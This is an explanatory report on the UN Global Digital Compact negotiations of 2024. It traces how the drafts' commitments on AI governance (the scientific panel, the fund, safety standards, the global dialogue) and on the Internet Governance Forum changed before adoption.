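# How the Global Digital Compact negotiations handled AI and the multistakeholder model

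## What was the Global Digital Compact, and how was it negotiated?

The Global Digital Compact (the Compact) is a non-binding agreement among United Nations (UN) member states on digital technology, including the internet, data and artificial intelligence. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 22 September 2024 at the Summit of the Future in New York. It is an annex to a much broader agreement, the Pact for the Future, which covers subjects ranging from development finance to reform of the Security Council. The Pact has a second annex, the Declaration on Future Generations, and the three texts together make up General Assembly resolution 79/1.

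The Compact has five objectives, and the drafters had settled their wording by the July 2024 draft, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024). Governments undertake to close "digital divides" (gaps in access to technology and in the ability to use it) and so speed up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. They also undertake to widen inclusion in the digital economy, to foster an open and safe digital space that respects human rights, and to advance "responsible, equitable and interoperable" approaches to data governance. The fifth objective is to enhance international governance of AI "for the benefit of humanity".

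Neither the Pact nor the Compact is legally binding on states. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, an emeritus professor of internet policy who reports on UN talks for the German domain registry, classes both as political recommendations in DENIC's *Quarterly report 03/2024* (2024). A resolution still has practical effects inside the UN, because it gives the Secretary-General work to do. The United Nations' *3rd plenary meeting* (2024), the verbatim record of the adoption, shows a Secretariat official warning delegates that two requests in the Compact would need extra money in 2025. The official could not yet estimate the cost of three others, including the new AI bodies, because governments had still to settle how these would work. Earlier in the meeting, Russia's representative, Sergey Vershinin, had called the Pact "simply a declaration, and a very vague one at that". His account and the official's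 are compatible on the AI bodies, because the Compact committed states to create them but governments had to hold further talks first.

### Who governs: two models

Much of the argument over the Compact was about who should take part in governing technology. Under the multistakeholder model, governments, companies, civil society, the technical community and academia take part in discussions and sometimes in decisions. In a multilateral (or intergovernmental) process, only governments negotiate and decide, though they may consult others.

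The technical community consists of the people and organisations that run and standardise the internet. ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is a California non-profit that coordinates domain names and the numerical addresses behind them. The IETF, or Internet Engineering Task Force, is an open association of engineers who write the standards that computers use to exchange data. Governments control neither organisation, and some object to that. Elena Zinovieva, a professor at the Moscow university MGIMO, points out that a US-registered subsidiary of ICANN manages the core technical functions. In an essay for the Russian International Affairs Council, Zinovieva argues that this gives Washington influence over decisions that belong to all states.

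The UN's role in internet governance dates back to the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. The summit led to the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual UN-convened meeting, open to all stakeholders, that discusses internet policy but takes no binding decisions. The Tunis meeting also produced the phrase "enhanced cooperation", a compromise that some governments have since read as a mandate for intergovernmental internet policymaking. Both subjects were due to be discussed again in 2025, when the IGF's mandate expired and the UN held its twenty-year review of the summit, known as WSIS+20. Governments negotiated the Compact in 2024, so its text on the IGF would serve as a precedent for the review.

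### From roadmap to mandate

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, began the work that led to the Compact in 2018, when he set up a High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation led by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma. The panel reported in 2019, and Guterres turned its recommendations into a Roadmap for Digital Cooperation in 2020. Later that year governments marked the UN's 75th anniversary with a declaration that included a pledge to improve digital cooperation. Guterres responded in 2021 with a report, *Our Common Agenda*, that proposed a Global Digital Compact.

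Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* quotes the original proposal, under which companies and civil society groups would join governments in a "multi-stakeholder digital technology track" ahead of the summit, with the aim of agreeing on the Compact there. The General Assembly chose an intergovernmental process instead. In the letter that launched the final phase (United Nations, 2023), the Assembly's President, Dennis Francis, described "intergovernmental consultations" on a text that would join the Pact "if intergovernmentally agreed". Francis asked the chairs to ensure that stakeholders could "participate and engage meaningfully", but only governments would decide on the text, including what it said about the multistakeholder model.

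Outside stakeholders had the most opportunity to take part in 2023. Between late March and mid-June the UN held eight "thematic deep-dives", which stakeholders could join remotely. One covered internet governance (13 April) and another covered AI and other emerging technologies (25 May). During this period Guterres issued a policy brief with detailed proposals, including an advisory body on AI and an annual Digital Cooperation Forum that IGF supporters came to see as a rival to the IGF. On 1 September the two ambassadors in charge summed up the consultations in an issues paper (Eneström and Gatete, 2023). According to Digital Watch, they found broad consensus that the IGF should keep a key role, and wrote that the Compact "should not duplicate existing forums and processes".

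These ambassadors were co-facilitators, which in UN practice means they drafted the text and chaired the talks. Anna Karin Eneström of Sweden served throughout, first with Rwanda and then with Zambia. According to the UN's process page, *Global Digital Compact*, the Assembly's President appointed Rwanda and Sweden in October 2022, and Sweden and Zambia on 10 October 2023. The signatures match, since Claver Gatete of Rwanda signed the 2023 issues paper and Chola Milambo of Zambia signed the 2024 letters. Sweden and Zambia therefore produced every draft of the Compact. *The Global Digital Compact* (2024), an analysis of the second revised draft, mistakenly says that Rwanda replaced Zambia in October 2023, and one entry in Digital Watch's timeline wrongly pairs Rwanda with Zambia and leaves out Sweden.

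### The drafts

Early in 2024 the co-facilitators heard governments and stakeholders on separate days, on 12 and 13 February and again on 29 February and 1 March. They then issued a "zero draft", the UN's name for a first full text before negotiation. IISD's *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft Outlines Objectives, Ways to Achieve Them* (2024) reported its release. The letter that accompanied the first revision (Eneström and Milambo, 2024) gives the timetable for the next stage. Stakeholders had online sessions with the co-facilitators in April, May, June and August, but took no part in the readings of the text.

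| Text | Date (2024) | What governments did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | 1 April | Gave it a first reading on 2 and 3 May |
| Rev.1 | 15 May | Scheduled a section-by-section reading for 6 and 7 June, with more meetings on 20 and 21 June |
| Rev.2 | 26 June | Discussed it informally from 1 to 3 July |
| Rev.3 | 11 July, circulated 12 July | Broke silence on 16 July |
| Rev.4 | 27 August | Broke silence again before a deadline of 29 August |
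| September text | 6 September | Received it through the Assembly's President |

### Silence, twice broken

For Rev.3, the co-facilitators stopped holding readings and used the silence procedure, in which a chair circulates a text with a deadline and the text counts as agreed unless a state objects in time. An objection "breaks" the silence and talks resume. According to *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024), an analysis by DNSRF, a research group on the domain name system, talks resume only on the disputed passages. Any paragraph that drew no objection by the July deadline was therefore close to final.

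The silence procedure is older than the Covid-19 pandemic, to which both DNSRF and the Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3* (2024) trace it. IISD's *Governments Reach Agreement on Review of ECOSOC* (2018) describes two ambassadors placing a draft resolution under silence for four days in July 2018. In 2020, when delegates could not meet, the Assembly added a stronger version in which silence of at least 72 hours could replace its own decision. In 2024, the procedure was again used to test whether a text was ready for a decision in the hall. A state that broke silence could reopen a passage but could not veto the Compact by itself.

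The deadline for Rev.3 was 3 p.m. in New York on Tuesday 16 July. Forty-five minutes later Chris Disspain, who works in the domain-name industry, told an ICANN mailing list that silence was broken. His message, cited here as *Blog on the GDC and Internet governance* (Disspain, 2024), listed those responsible as "G77 India Russia US CANZ UK EC and others." The G77 is the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, and CANZ stands for Canada, Australia and New Zealand. "EC" almost certainly meant the European Commission rather than Ecuador, because two other accounts name the European Union. *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (Surasky, 2024) lists the EU with the G77, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Australia. DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (Kleinwächter, 2024) counts more than ten states and names the EU, the US, Russia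 and the G77. Disspain's message is the only evidence that Britain objected, or that India did so separately from the G77. The UN published no list, and an ICANN official said on the same mailing list that the information was not public.

The members of this wide alliance had different complaints. Surasky identifies three blocks of text that were reopened for negotiation: internet governance, AI governance, and the follow-up to the Compact. According to Kleinwächter, Western governments disliked the proposals for new institutions and processes and thought the support for the IGF was too weak. Surasky describes a three-way dispute over AI among the United States, China and the European Union, while developing countries pressed for AI to be treated as a global good and the G77 was divided internally.

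The co-facilitators called governments back on 19 August to discuss the contested passages, and a week later put Rev.4 under a silence procedure with less than three days to object. In DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024), Kleinwächter names Russia and members of the G77, including India, Eritrea and Iran, as objecting this time, but no Western government. These governments objected mainly to the references to human rights and the condemnation of internet shutdowns, in which a state cuts off its population's access.

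They won some changes. Fiona Alexander, a former US internet-policy official, posted the text of 6 September to the ICANN list, and another subscriber replied that it differed from Rev.4 in just two places (Alexander, 2024, *Latest on GDC*). Paragraph 29(d) now had weaker language on shutdowns, and paragraph 31(f) said "exploitation" instead of "abuse". Justin Fair of the US State Department confirmed that the co-facilitators had altered only two paragraphs, and added that most delegations did not want to reopen the Compact. By then delegations had a bigger worry, because states had also broken silence on the Pact itself (IISD, 2024, *Silence Broken on Summit of the Future Outcomes, Talks Continue*).

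### The adoption

Governments therefore arrived at the summit on 22 September without having formally agreed the package, and Russia made this its opening argument. Vershinin reminded the Assembly that its own 2022 resolution required the Pact to be "agreed in advance by consensus through intergovernmental negotiations". In his account, no such negotiations had taken place, because delegations had never sat at one table and worked through the Pact by section and paragraph. For the Compact, at least, this is hard to reconcile with the co-facilitators' letter of May, which set aside two days for reading Rev.1 section by section. In such a reading, however, delegations comment on the text rather than draft it together, and the co-facilitators decide what goes into the next version, which was Russia's main complaint.

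Vershinin then introduced an amendment sponsored by Belarus, North Korea, Iran, Nicaragua, Russia and Syria. Its text had been issued two days earlier as document A/79/L.3, under the same title as the resolution it would amend, the United Nations' *The Pact for the Future* (2024). The amendment would have added a paragraph to the Pact reaffirming that the UN "shall be driven by intergovernmental decision-making process" and must not intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any State", a rule from Article 2(7) of the UN Charter. The paragraph would also have asked the Secretary-General to evaluate UN bodies for compliance with that rule and for duplicated work. It did not mention the internet, but a general statement that governments decide would have affected how every reference to other stakeholders in the annexes was read. The United Nations news service interpreted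 the amendment as an attempt to play down the role of civil society and the private sector.

The Assembly never voted on the amendment, because it passed a motion to take no action on it. The Republic of the Congo proposed the motion for the African Group, and Mexico and Cameroon backed it. Mexico's delegate complained that nobody had raised the amendment's text during the negotiations. Venezuela's delegate, speaking also for Iran and Syria, replied that they had raised its substance and others had ignored it. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Sudan and the amendment's six sponsors voted against. China, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia were among those abstaining, and 28 of the UN's 193 members recorded no position.

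The Assembly then turned to the Pact. Its President, Philémon Yang, asked whether members wished to adopt the draft resolution, heard no objection, and declared it adopted without a vote.

Zinovieva's essay runs these two steps together, stating that the Assembly adopted the Pact and its annexes "as 143 states voted in its favor". The verbatim record shows that the 143 votes were for setting the amendment aside. No tally exists for the Compact itself, and the 143 votes don't measure support for it, because a government could dislike parts of the text and still vote to block a last-minute change. Mexico's delegate came close to saying so, telling the Assembly that Mexico too would have liked to propose amendments.

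Kleinwächter's word for the adoption in the quarterly report, "unanimously", errs in the other direction by overstating the agreement. Vershinin had announced that if the amendment failed, Russia would dissociate itself from the consensus on the Pact and the Compact, especially on disarmament, the participation of non-governmental organisations and the UN's human rights office. Dissociation lets a state record its disagreement without blocking adoption. China had abstained on the Congolese motion, but the next day a foreign ministry spokesperson welcomed the Compact and promised to promote global digital governance "with the UN as the main channel", in remarks quoted in the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024).

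## How did the commitments on AI change from draft to draft?

In February 2024 the co-facilitators circulated an outline of the Compact in which the chapter on AI was only a placeholder. Eneström told the United Nations consultation of 29 February that they had left it open "pending ongoing UN discussions", and that the zero draft would not have the same gap. Uganda, speaking for the G77, replied that talks elsewhere on AI should not pre-empt the Compact. (Unofficial machine transcripts are the source for this meeting and for the one on 5 April, so quotations from them may be slightly off.)

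Milambo presented the zero draft to the United Nations meeting of 5 April and traced its AI proposals to the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, the work of the High-level Advisory Body on AI, and submissions to the co-facilitators. The Assembly had negotiated the resolution, a US initiative, in parallel with the compact and adopted it by consensus on 21 March as resolution 78/265. The Advisory Body, a group of experts appointed by Guterres, had published an interim report and was working on a final one.

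Singapore, speaking for a group of 55 small states, wanted the AI language to stay flexible while the Advisory Body refined its recommendations, and Australia and Canada did not want to pre-empt those recommendations. But the Advisory Body did not publish its final report until 19 September, three days before the summit, when the text of the Compact was nearly final.

The AI section grew from nine paragraphs in the zero draft to fourteen in the adopted text (paragraphs 50 to 63) but lost most of its figures and fixed intervals.

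| Text | Panel's reports | Who takes part in the dialogue | Money | UN's role | Safety standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | Every six months | Experts from five groups, one of them governmental | Fund, 100 million dollar target | "central" | Harmonise them |
| Rev.1 | No interval | Government experts | Fund, 100 million dollars initially | "vital" | Make them interoperable |
| Rev.2 | Annual | Member states, with stakeholder inputs | Fund, no amount | "critical" | Make them interoperable |
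| Rev.3 | Not mentioned | Governments "and all relevant stakeholders" | Financing options | "important" | Share best practices instead |
| Adopted text | Not mentioned | As in Rev.3 | Voluntary financing options | "important" | As in Rev.3 |

### The Scientific Panel

The United Nations zero draft proposed an International Scientific Panel on AI that would assess risks and opportunities, report every six months and provide "early warning" when necessary. The panel would also support work on common assessment methods, definitions and taxonomies (schemes for classifying AI systems). This last task could have mattered most, because a definition determines which systems a rule covers.

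Rev.1 dropped the early warnings and the six-month interval, extended the Panel's remit to other emerging technologies, and added "mitigation measures" to its work on methods and definitions. Rev.2 limited the remit to AI again, restored a timetable, now of annual reports, and required "balanced geographic representation" among the members. It also removed the work on methods and definitions, leaving the Panel to help identify knowledge gaps and emerging opportunities and challenges. Rev.3 removed the reports. The Panel would now "promote scientific understanding" through assessments of impacts, risks and opportunities.

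The zero draft and Rev.1 both listed scientific consensus among the aims of AI governance. Rev.2 replaced "consensus" with "understanding", a change that Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* listed among the draft's notable removals. "Understanding" is weaker because a panel can promote it while its members disagree, whereas consensus would have given governments a common finding to act on.

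The wording on the Panel's independence became stronger. Up to Rev.2, "independent" described the Panel's assessments. In Rev.3 it described the Panel itself, and in the adopted text it is part of the name, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The co-facilitators probably made this last change in Rev.4, since they changed only two paragraphs after that draft and neither was about AI. But in September 2024 the Panel was still independent mainly in name, because the Compact has no rules on who nominates the members, who pays for their work or how they declare conflicts of interest. Governments left these rules to a later negotiation.

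### The fund

The zero draft asked the Secretary-General to set up a Global Fund for AI and Emerging Technologies for Sustainable Development, with a target of 100 million dollars at its launch in 2025. Governments, companies and foundations would have contributed voluntarily. The money would have paid for data sets, training and enough computing capacity to apply existing AI models to local data.

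Several governments were sceptical in April. Canada was "deeply concerned" about the number of new institutions and funds, the EU asked what they would cost, and Britain wanted "compelling evidence" that they were needed. Rev.1 still included the proposed figure for the fund, but as an "initial amount" rather than a target. Rev.2 kept the fund but dropped the amount, and the Secretary-General was to consult possible contributors and report within 12 months. Rev.3 dropped the fund too, leaving an invitation to the Secretary-General to develop "innovative financing options" for the Assembly to consider.

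After Rev.3, supporters of a fund won back slightly stronger wording. The adopted text "requests" the options instead of inviting them, and requires them to take into account the Advisory Body's recommendations on a Global Fund on AI. It also describes the options as voluntary, but this changed little because the original fund would also have depended on voluntary contributions. Developing countries still lost the decision to create a fund. The Secretary-General could have started looking for donors straight away under the zero draft, but the Compact required the Assembly to choose first among options that had not yet been written.

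### The UN's role and the aim of common standards

Successive drafts described the UN's role in AI governance as "central", then "vital", then "critical", then "important". The change from "vital" to "critical" means little, since the two words are near-synonyms. The other two changes matter more, because a body with a central role ranks above other venues, such as the G7 or the AI safety summits that governments had begun to hold in 2023, while several bodies can have an important role at once.

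The retreat was smaller than the adjectives alone suggest, because the verbs became stronger. The zero draft gave the UN a central role in "supporting" international AI governance. Rev.1 added "facilitating", which became "enabling" in Rev.2. From Rev.3 onwards the UN had an important role in "shaping, enabling and supporting" governance, and shaping it is a larger task than supporting it. Governments that wanted a leading UN appear to have accepted a modest adjective in return for a stronger verb, but no public statement confirms this.

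The commitment on safety standards weakened between the zero draft and Rev.3, and nothing was added to compensate. The zero draft called for the "harmonization of norms, safety standards and risk management". In Rev.1 and the United Nations text of Rev.2, governments would instead support "interoperable norms, safety standards as well as risk management". Interoperable standards can differ from country to country as long as they work together, so that a developer who has tested a system in one country doesn't have to start again in the next. In Rev.3 the aim became interoperability "through sharing best practices and promoting common understanding", which governments can do without changing their own practices.

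In the Compact, governments no longer made common safety standards an aim of their own cooperation. The Compact still calls on standards development organisations, the technical bodies that write industrial standards, to work together on interoperable AI standards that uphold "safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights". The governments also kept a promise, first made in Rev.2, to promote transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight" of AI systems.

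A smaller commitment, on UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, weakened in the same way. The zero draft committed governments to "adhere to" the Recommendation. Rev.1 classed it as a voluntary instrument, and from Rev.2 onward governments only had to take it "into account".

### A worked example: who takes part in the Global Dialogue

The zero draft proposed an annual dialogue among "expert representatives" of civil society, academia, the technical community, the private sector and government AI safety institutes "or other equivalent offices". AI safety institutes are public bodies that test advanced AI models, and few countries had one in April 2024. Governments would therefore have been one of five groups in the dialogue, represented by specialists rather than diplomats.

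Rev.1 removed the other four groups and turned the dialogue into an International Contact Group on AI Governance, made up of experts from the parts of government "responsible for AI safety and governance". It would meet once a year alongside major UN conferences. Companies, academics and civil society would support its work from outside, through events such as the AI for Good Summit, a yearly conference run by the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* listed the new name among the key changes but did not mention the new membership.

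Rev.2 restored the earlier name, the Annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but changed the participants. The dialogue would bring together "Member States", which no longer had to send experts. Stakeholders could provide "inputs", as could the Scientific Panel through its reports. Digital Watch summarised this as "reverting to the idea of a Global Dialogue", which is accurate only about the title. Of the five versions, Rev.2 was the most intergovernmental in its choice of participants, even though its opening paragraph on AI now referred to the "meaningful participation of all stakeholders".

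Rev.3 brought stakeholders back, with a Global Dialogue "involving governments and all relevant stakeholders", and the adopted text keeps those words. The terms are vaguer than in the zero draft. The text does not list the groups, so somebody still had to decide who was relevant, and "involving" could mean anything from taking part in the main discussions to attending a side event. The text also no longer set an annual interval for the Dialogue. After Rev.3, the co-facilitators dropped a clause under which the Panel's work "could" inform the Dialogue, leaving the two new bodies with no formal connection.

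Whoever wrote the detailed rules would therefore settle the question, and later drafts gave governments more control over writing them. The zero draft asked the co-facilitators of the next negotiation to prepare terms for both bodies "in consultation with relevant stakeholders". Rev.1 and Rev.2 had them consult member states and stakeholders together. From Rev.3 onwards, they were to identify the terms through "an intergovernmental process" and consult everyone else. Rev.3 also restored stakeholders' place in the Dialogue, but left governments to negotiate what that place would be. The Assembly had the final decision in every version.

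### Why military AI is outside the Compact

Governments limited the Compact to "the non-military domain", so its commitments on AI do not extend to autonomous weapons, targeting software or other military systems. The zero draft mentioned only "non-military AI safety", as a subject for the dialogue, and Rev.1 had no equivalent. Rev.2 applied the phrase "the non-military domain" to AI systems and to several passages on cybersecurity. Rev.3 moved the phrase to the fourth paragraph, where it covers the whole agreement. It also dropped a reference to international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, that Rev.2 had introduced.

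Resolution 78/265 was probably the model, because it too is limited to AI in the non-military domain. Rev.3 also replaces Rev.2's reference to the "design, development, deployment and use" of technology with the resolution's list of eleven stages in a system's life, from "pre-design" to "decommissioning". Governments had already agreed on that wording in March, which made it a safe choice for a text about to go under the silence procedure.

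Some delegations did not want the limit. In April the Holy See favoured including language on peace and security in the AI section, and Armenia pointed to the risks of AI "in the military domain". Guatemala also wanted the subject covered, but in the technology chapter of the Pact for the Future rather than in the Compact.

On 1 July, between Rev.2 and Rev.3, the Assembly adopted its other AI resolution of 2024, the Chinese-led 78/311 on capacity-building. Its influence is harder to find, because most of the Compact's language on training, open models and computing power for developing countries was already in Rev.2, and the main change to that part in Rev.3 was the removal of the fund.

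### What governments asked for

The United States opposed new institutions from the start. In February its delegate rejected "mandating new institutions or duplicative processes", and in April added that any recommendation for UN governance of AI should rest on "rigorous analysis" and not duplicate existing work. The United States preferred to strengthen existing UN bodies and build on resolution 78/265, which emphasizes using AI for development.

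The EU took a similar but more open position. Its ambassador called the AI section "very detailed and ambitious" and questioned the "added value and feasibility" of doing these things at the UN. The EU considered other forums already well advanced on defining AI, assessing its risks and reporting incidents. Still, it looked forward to discussing the Scientific Panel. In February it had said the multistakeholder model should apply to AI as well as to the internet.

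China wanted the UN to be the "main channel" for global AI governance, with full and equal participation for developing countries and more help in building their capacity. It offered its own Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 as a reference for rulemaking. It also asked governments to oppose using technological advantages in AI to spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' affairs. No draft included this request in its AI section.

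The G77, with which China aligned itself, sought a "leading role" for the UN and the transfer of technology and knowledge to its members. It considered the zero draft's AI proposals "a good basis". But it shared some of the Western worry about new bodies and would consider them only where they filled a gap, because the UN was short of money. The disagreement was thus more about whether AI governance already had adequate institutions than about whether duplication was bad. For the United States and the EU, it largely did, in institutions where they had influence but many G77 members had no seat.

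Costa Rica, by contrast, objected that the proposals were too weak. Its delegate welcomed the Panel, the Dialogue and the fund, but asked where the decisions that the Panel and the Dialogue were meant to inform would be made, and called for a dedicated body on emerging technologies. No later draft specified where, and the Panel and the Dialogue can only assess and discuss, not make decisions.

Russia did not speak at the April meeting and did not mention AI in its speech at the summit. In *Statement by Deputy Foreign Minister of the Russian Federation Sergey Vershinin*, Vershinin objected that the Compact would help "attempts to put non-governmental entities and governments on an equal footing" in decisions on technology, and would create review mechanisms with unclear mandates. The first objection is weak when applied to the AI section, because the new bodies take no decisions and governments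 were to write their rules. Zinovieva is more explicit about AI in an essay for the Russian International Affairs Council, arguing that cooperation within the UN, as an intergovernmental organisation, would help to develop fair rules for regulating it. The essay is commentary, not official policy.

### Which changes have a known author

Some additions closely match what a government or group had requested. Rev.1 included China's February phrase about the "full and equal participation of all countries". It also included a "balanced, inclusive and risk-based approach" to emerging technologies, a month after the EU had asked for one that was "balanced, technology-neutral, and risk-based". Rev.1 addressed AI's effects on labour and employment, as the G77 had asked. A paragraph in Rev.2 on AI systems that "advance, protect and preserve linguistic and cultural diversity" reflects requests from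 both the EU and the French-speaking countries. The French-speaking countries had cited resolution 78/265 as their basis, so the resolution was the common source.

The deletions are much harder to attribute. Britain doubted that common definitions and standards were the best use of the UN's energy, and Canada said the references to AI safety and standards needed clarification. Both positions are consistent with the later deletions. But these statements date from April, and the safety standards stayed in the text until July, so the statements don't show who removed the standards in Rev.3, who cut the 100 million dollars in Rev.2 or who reopened the Dialogue to stakeholders. Canada also called the UN's role in AI "important" in April, and Rev.3 uses the same word, but the co-facilitators had tried "vital" and "critical" in between, so the match doesn't show that Canada was responsible.

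### After adoption

In August 2025, the General Assembly concluded the negotiation that the Compact had ordered by adopting resolution 79/325. It gave the Panel 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, and asked them for one summary report a year, to be presented at the Global Dialogue. Governments therefore restored the annual reports of Rev.2 and the link between the Panel and the Dialogue, both of which the co-facilitators had removed in the summer of 2024. They scheduled the Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026, alongside the AI for Good Summit, and for New York in 2027. The resolution still covers only non-military AI.

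Russia dissociated itself from the Compact but still took an interest in its results. At the summit, Vershinin said that the provisions without consensus imposed no obligations and could not be carried automatically into other UN documents. Fifteen months later, Interfax (2025) reported that the Foreign Ministry's board had met to plan how to defend Russia's approaches to AI in negotiations and had given "special attention" to the Panel and the Dialogue.

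## Did the Compact threaten to sideline the Internet Governance Forum?

Supporters of the IGF worried about the Compact almost a year before there was a draft. In a May 2023 policy brief, the United Nations Secretary-General suggested that the Compact could task him with convening an annual Digital Cooperation Forum. Governments, companies and civil society would use it to review progress on the Compact, compare experience and look for problems that no existing body was handling. The Secretariat would write a report for each meeting, and an advisory group with rotating membership would help prepare the agenda. Participants would not negotiate texts.

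Much of this is also true of the IGF, which makes no binding decisions either. The main difference was scope. Guterres proposed a "hub-and-spoke arrangement" with the new forum as the hub and the IGF as a spoke. The new forum would deal with digital policy as a whole, while the IGF would support the Compact's internet governance objectives alongside ICANN and the IETF. But people at the IGF were already discussing much more than the internet, and AI was high on the agenda of its October 2023 meeting in Kyoto. The brief also described participation as "tripartite", with no separate place for the technical community, which the IGF treats as its own group.

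Fiona Alexander argued against the proposed UN forum in an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, after the IGF's Kyoto meeting, which more than 6,000 people had attended in person. The IGF community had written to the UN leadership asking it to strengthen the IGF instead, and the advisory network of the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of 38 democracies, had also raised objections. Alexander's greater fear was that Russia, China and other authoritarian governments could use a new UN forum to move internet policy into government hands. The brief only partly supports this fear. It describes the framework as "driven by Member States", but it also gives companies and civil society seats in the forum and on its advisory group. The more likely danger was that ministers, companies and donors would have less time and money for the IGF.

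Guterres argued that policy discussions were "fragmented and irregular", that bodies duplicated each other's work, and that nobody had brought governments and other groups together properly on data or AI. An annex to the brief listed the existing forums in five categories. The list's length supported his point about fragmentation but also helped critics who thought the UN already had enough forums.

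The co-facilitators left the proposal out of both their September 2023 summary and the zero draft. In the summary, they did record "an expressed need to identify and address gaps", in a passage that Digital Watch quotes. Within a day of the zero draft's release, Carter (2024), in *GDC zero draft*, a message to the ICANN mailing list from an official of the Australian domain registry, counted the omission among the "wins". Neither the summary nor the draft gives a reason for the omission, but it came after months of consultations in which many had criticised the forum.

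### The wording on the IGF

With the new forum gone, the argument turned to how the Compact should describe the Internet Governance Forum. The co-facilitators rewrote that description in every draft.

| Text | Description of the IGF | Money for the IGF | Its part in following up the Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | "durable bottom-up multistakeholder platform" | Not mentioned | Advance the internet governance commitments |
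| Rev.1 | "central forum for multistakeholder discussion" | "financial support" | Set up an annual discussion track on the whole Compact |
| Rev.2 | "central role" in multistakeholder discussion | "financial support" | As in Rev.1 |
| Rev.3 | "primary multistakeholder platform" | "voluntary funding" | Consider an annual track, as part of the WSIS+20 review |
| Adopted text | "primary multi-stakeholder platform" | "voluntary funding" | Help to carry out the Compact, with no annual track |

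The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft* (2024) would have committed governments to uphold the IGF's role in "maintaining a universal, free and secure Internet". This overstated the IGF's role, because the IGF discusses the internet and does not maintain it. The draft promised no funding.

Rev.1 added financial support for the IGF and invited it to run an annual track through which all stakeholders could contribute to the Compact's commitments. This would have given the IGF part of the role that Guterres had wanted for the Digital Cooperation Forum. But the co-facilitators also shortened the description of who governs the internet to "all states and other stakeholders", which put governments first and didn't name anyone else.

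In Rev.2 of the United Nations text, governments would "reaffirm multilateral and multistakeholder approaches to Internet governance", which gave processes open only to governments the same standing as the IGF. But the same sentence endorsed the NETmundial principles, which governments, companies, engineers and civil society had drawn up together at a meeting in São Paulo in 2014. The reference was timely because a follow-up process, NETmundial+10, had just produced a new statement on strengthening internet governance, as CENTR's *Internet Governance Revamped?* (2024) reported.

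In Rev.3 the co-facilitators removed the word "multilateral" and the NETmundial principles. They listed the stakeholder groups by name again and called the IGF the "primary" platform for discussing internet governance. According to the Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3 Matrix* (2024), the new wording matched what governments had agreed at the ten-year review of WSIS in 2015.

In return, IGF supporters had to accept a change from "financial support" to "voluntary funding". The earlier phrase left open where the money would come from, so they could have cited it when asking for a share of the UN's regular budget. The new phrase described how the IGF was already funded. Rev.3 also weakened the invitation to run an annual track, since the IGF was now only to "consider" one.

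### Was paragraph 27 watered down?

DNSRF compared Rev.3 with Rev.4 and concluded that paragraph 27 had become "slightly watered down". It said the text had changed from saying internet governance "must remain" global to saying it would "continue to be global", which DNSRF took as approval "for now".

The adopted text doesn't support this, since the wording on this point became stronger after Rev.3. Rev.3 has "must remain global in nature", and the final version, in the United Nations' *Annex I*, has "must continue to be global and multi-stakeholder in nature". Both use "must", and "continue to be" means the same as "remain". The main change is the addition of "multi-stakeholder", which makes the sentence cover who takes part in internet governance as well as its reach. The co-facilitators probably added the word in Rev.4, because DNSRF's summary of the paragraph in that draft refers to the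 "global, multistakeholder nature" of internet governance.

The Compact still does not make the stakeholder groups equal. They take part "in accordance with their respective roles and responsibilities", a phrase that goes back to the Tunis summit, where governments also declared that authority over internet-related public policy belonged to states. A government that prefers intergovernmental control can accept the word "multi-stakeholder" and still rely on the older phrase.

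DNSRF had a stronger case about the next sentence, in which governments reaffirm that internet governance should follow the outcomes of the Geneva and Tunis summits, "including in relation to enhanced cooperation". The Tunis text defines the purpose of enhanced cooperation as enabling governments, "on an equal footing", to carry out their responsibilities in international internet policy, though not in day-to-day technical matters. Some governments conclude that they need a new body of their own, while others reply that existing organisations can do the job. Two UN working groups later tried to settle the question, but both ended without agreement.

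The analysis warns that the phrase "enhanced cooperation" "reopens the door" to alternative bodies, but that possibility was never fully ruled out. Rev.2 and Rev.3 both committed governments to the 2005 Tunis Agenda, which contains the enhanced cooperation passages. The final text singles those passages out, so a government asking for a new body can now cite the Compact as well as the Tunis Agenda. But the Compact doesn't create a body or start a negotiation, and it leaves the disagreement about the phrase unresolved.

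The other late changes were mixed. In Rev.3, governments reaffirmed the IGF's role and said they "uphold and support" it. In the later text, they "acknowledge the importance" of the IGF and "support" it. They also linked voluntary funding to participation from developing countries. DNSRF read this as a limit on what new money could pay for, but the word "also" in the phrase "also to this end" leaves room for other uses.

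The annual track disappeared in Rev.4. Paragraph 68 instead commits governments to build on the WSIS forums, "in particular" the IGF and its national and regional offshoots, and invites the WSIS+20 review to work out how these forums can help. The IGF therefore kept a role in carrying out the Compact but lost the only specific task any draft had offered it. In *What the Global Digital Compact taught us about future internet governance debates* (2024), Byron Holland, head of the Canadian domain registry, treats the final wording on internet governance as a compromise between governments, and the text fits that description.

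### From Geneva to New York

A second worry was that the important discussions might move from Geneva to New York, even if the IGF carried on as before. Most of the UN's work on the internet takes place in Geneva, where the ITU and the IGF secretariat have their offices and where governments review progress on WSIS each year. But diplomats in New York had negotiated the Compact and might also run the follow-up.

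Critics saw this as a difference in habits as well as location. DFRLab's *a brave new reality after the UN’s Global Digital Compact* (2024), from a research group at the Atlantic Council, argued that UN headquarters was unfamiliar with multistakeholder processes. The contrast can be exaggerated, since the UN department that supports the IGF is part of the Secretariat in New York and the Secretary-General convenes the IGF each year.

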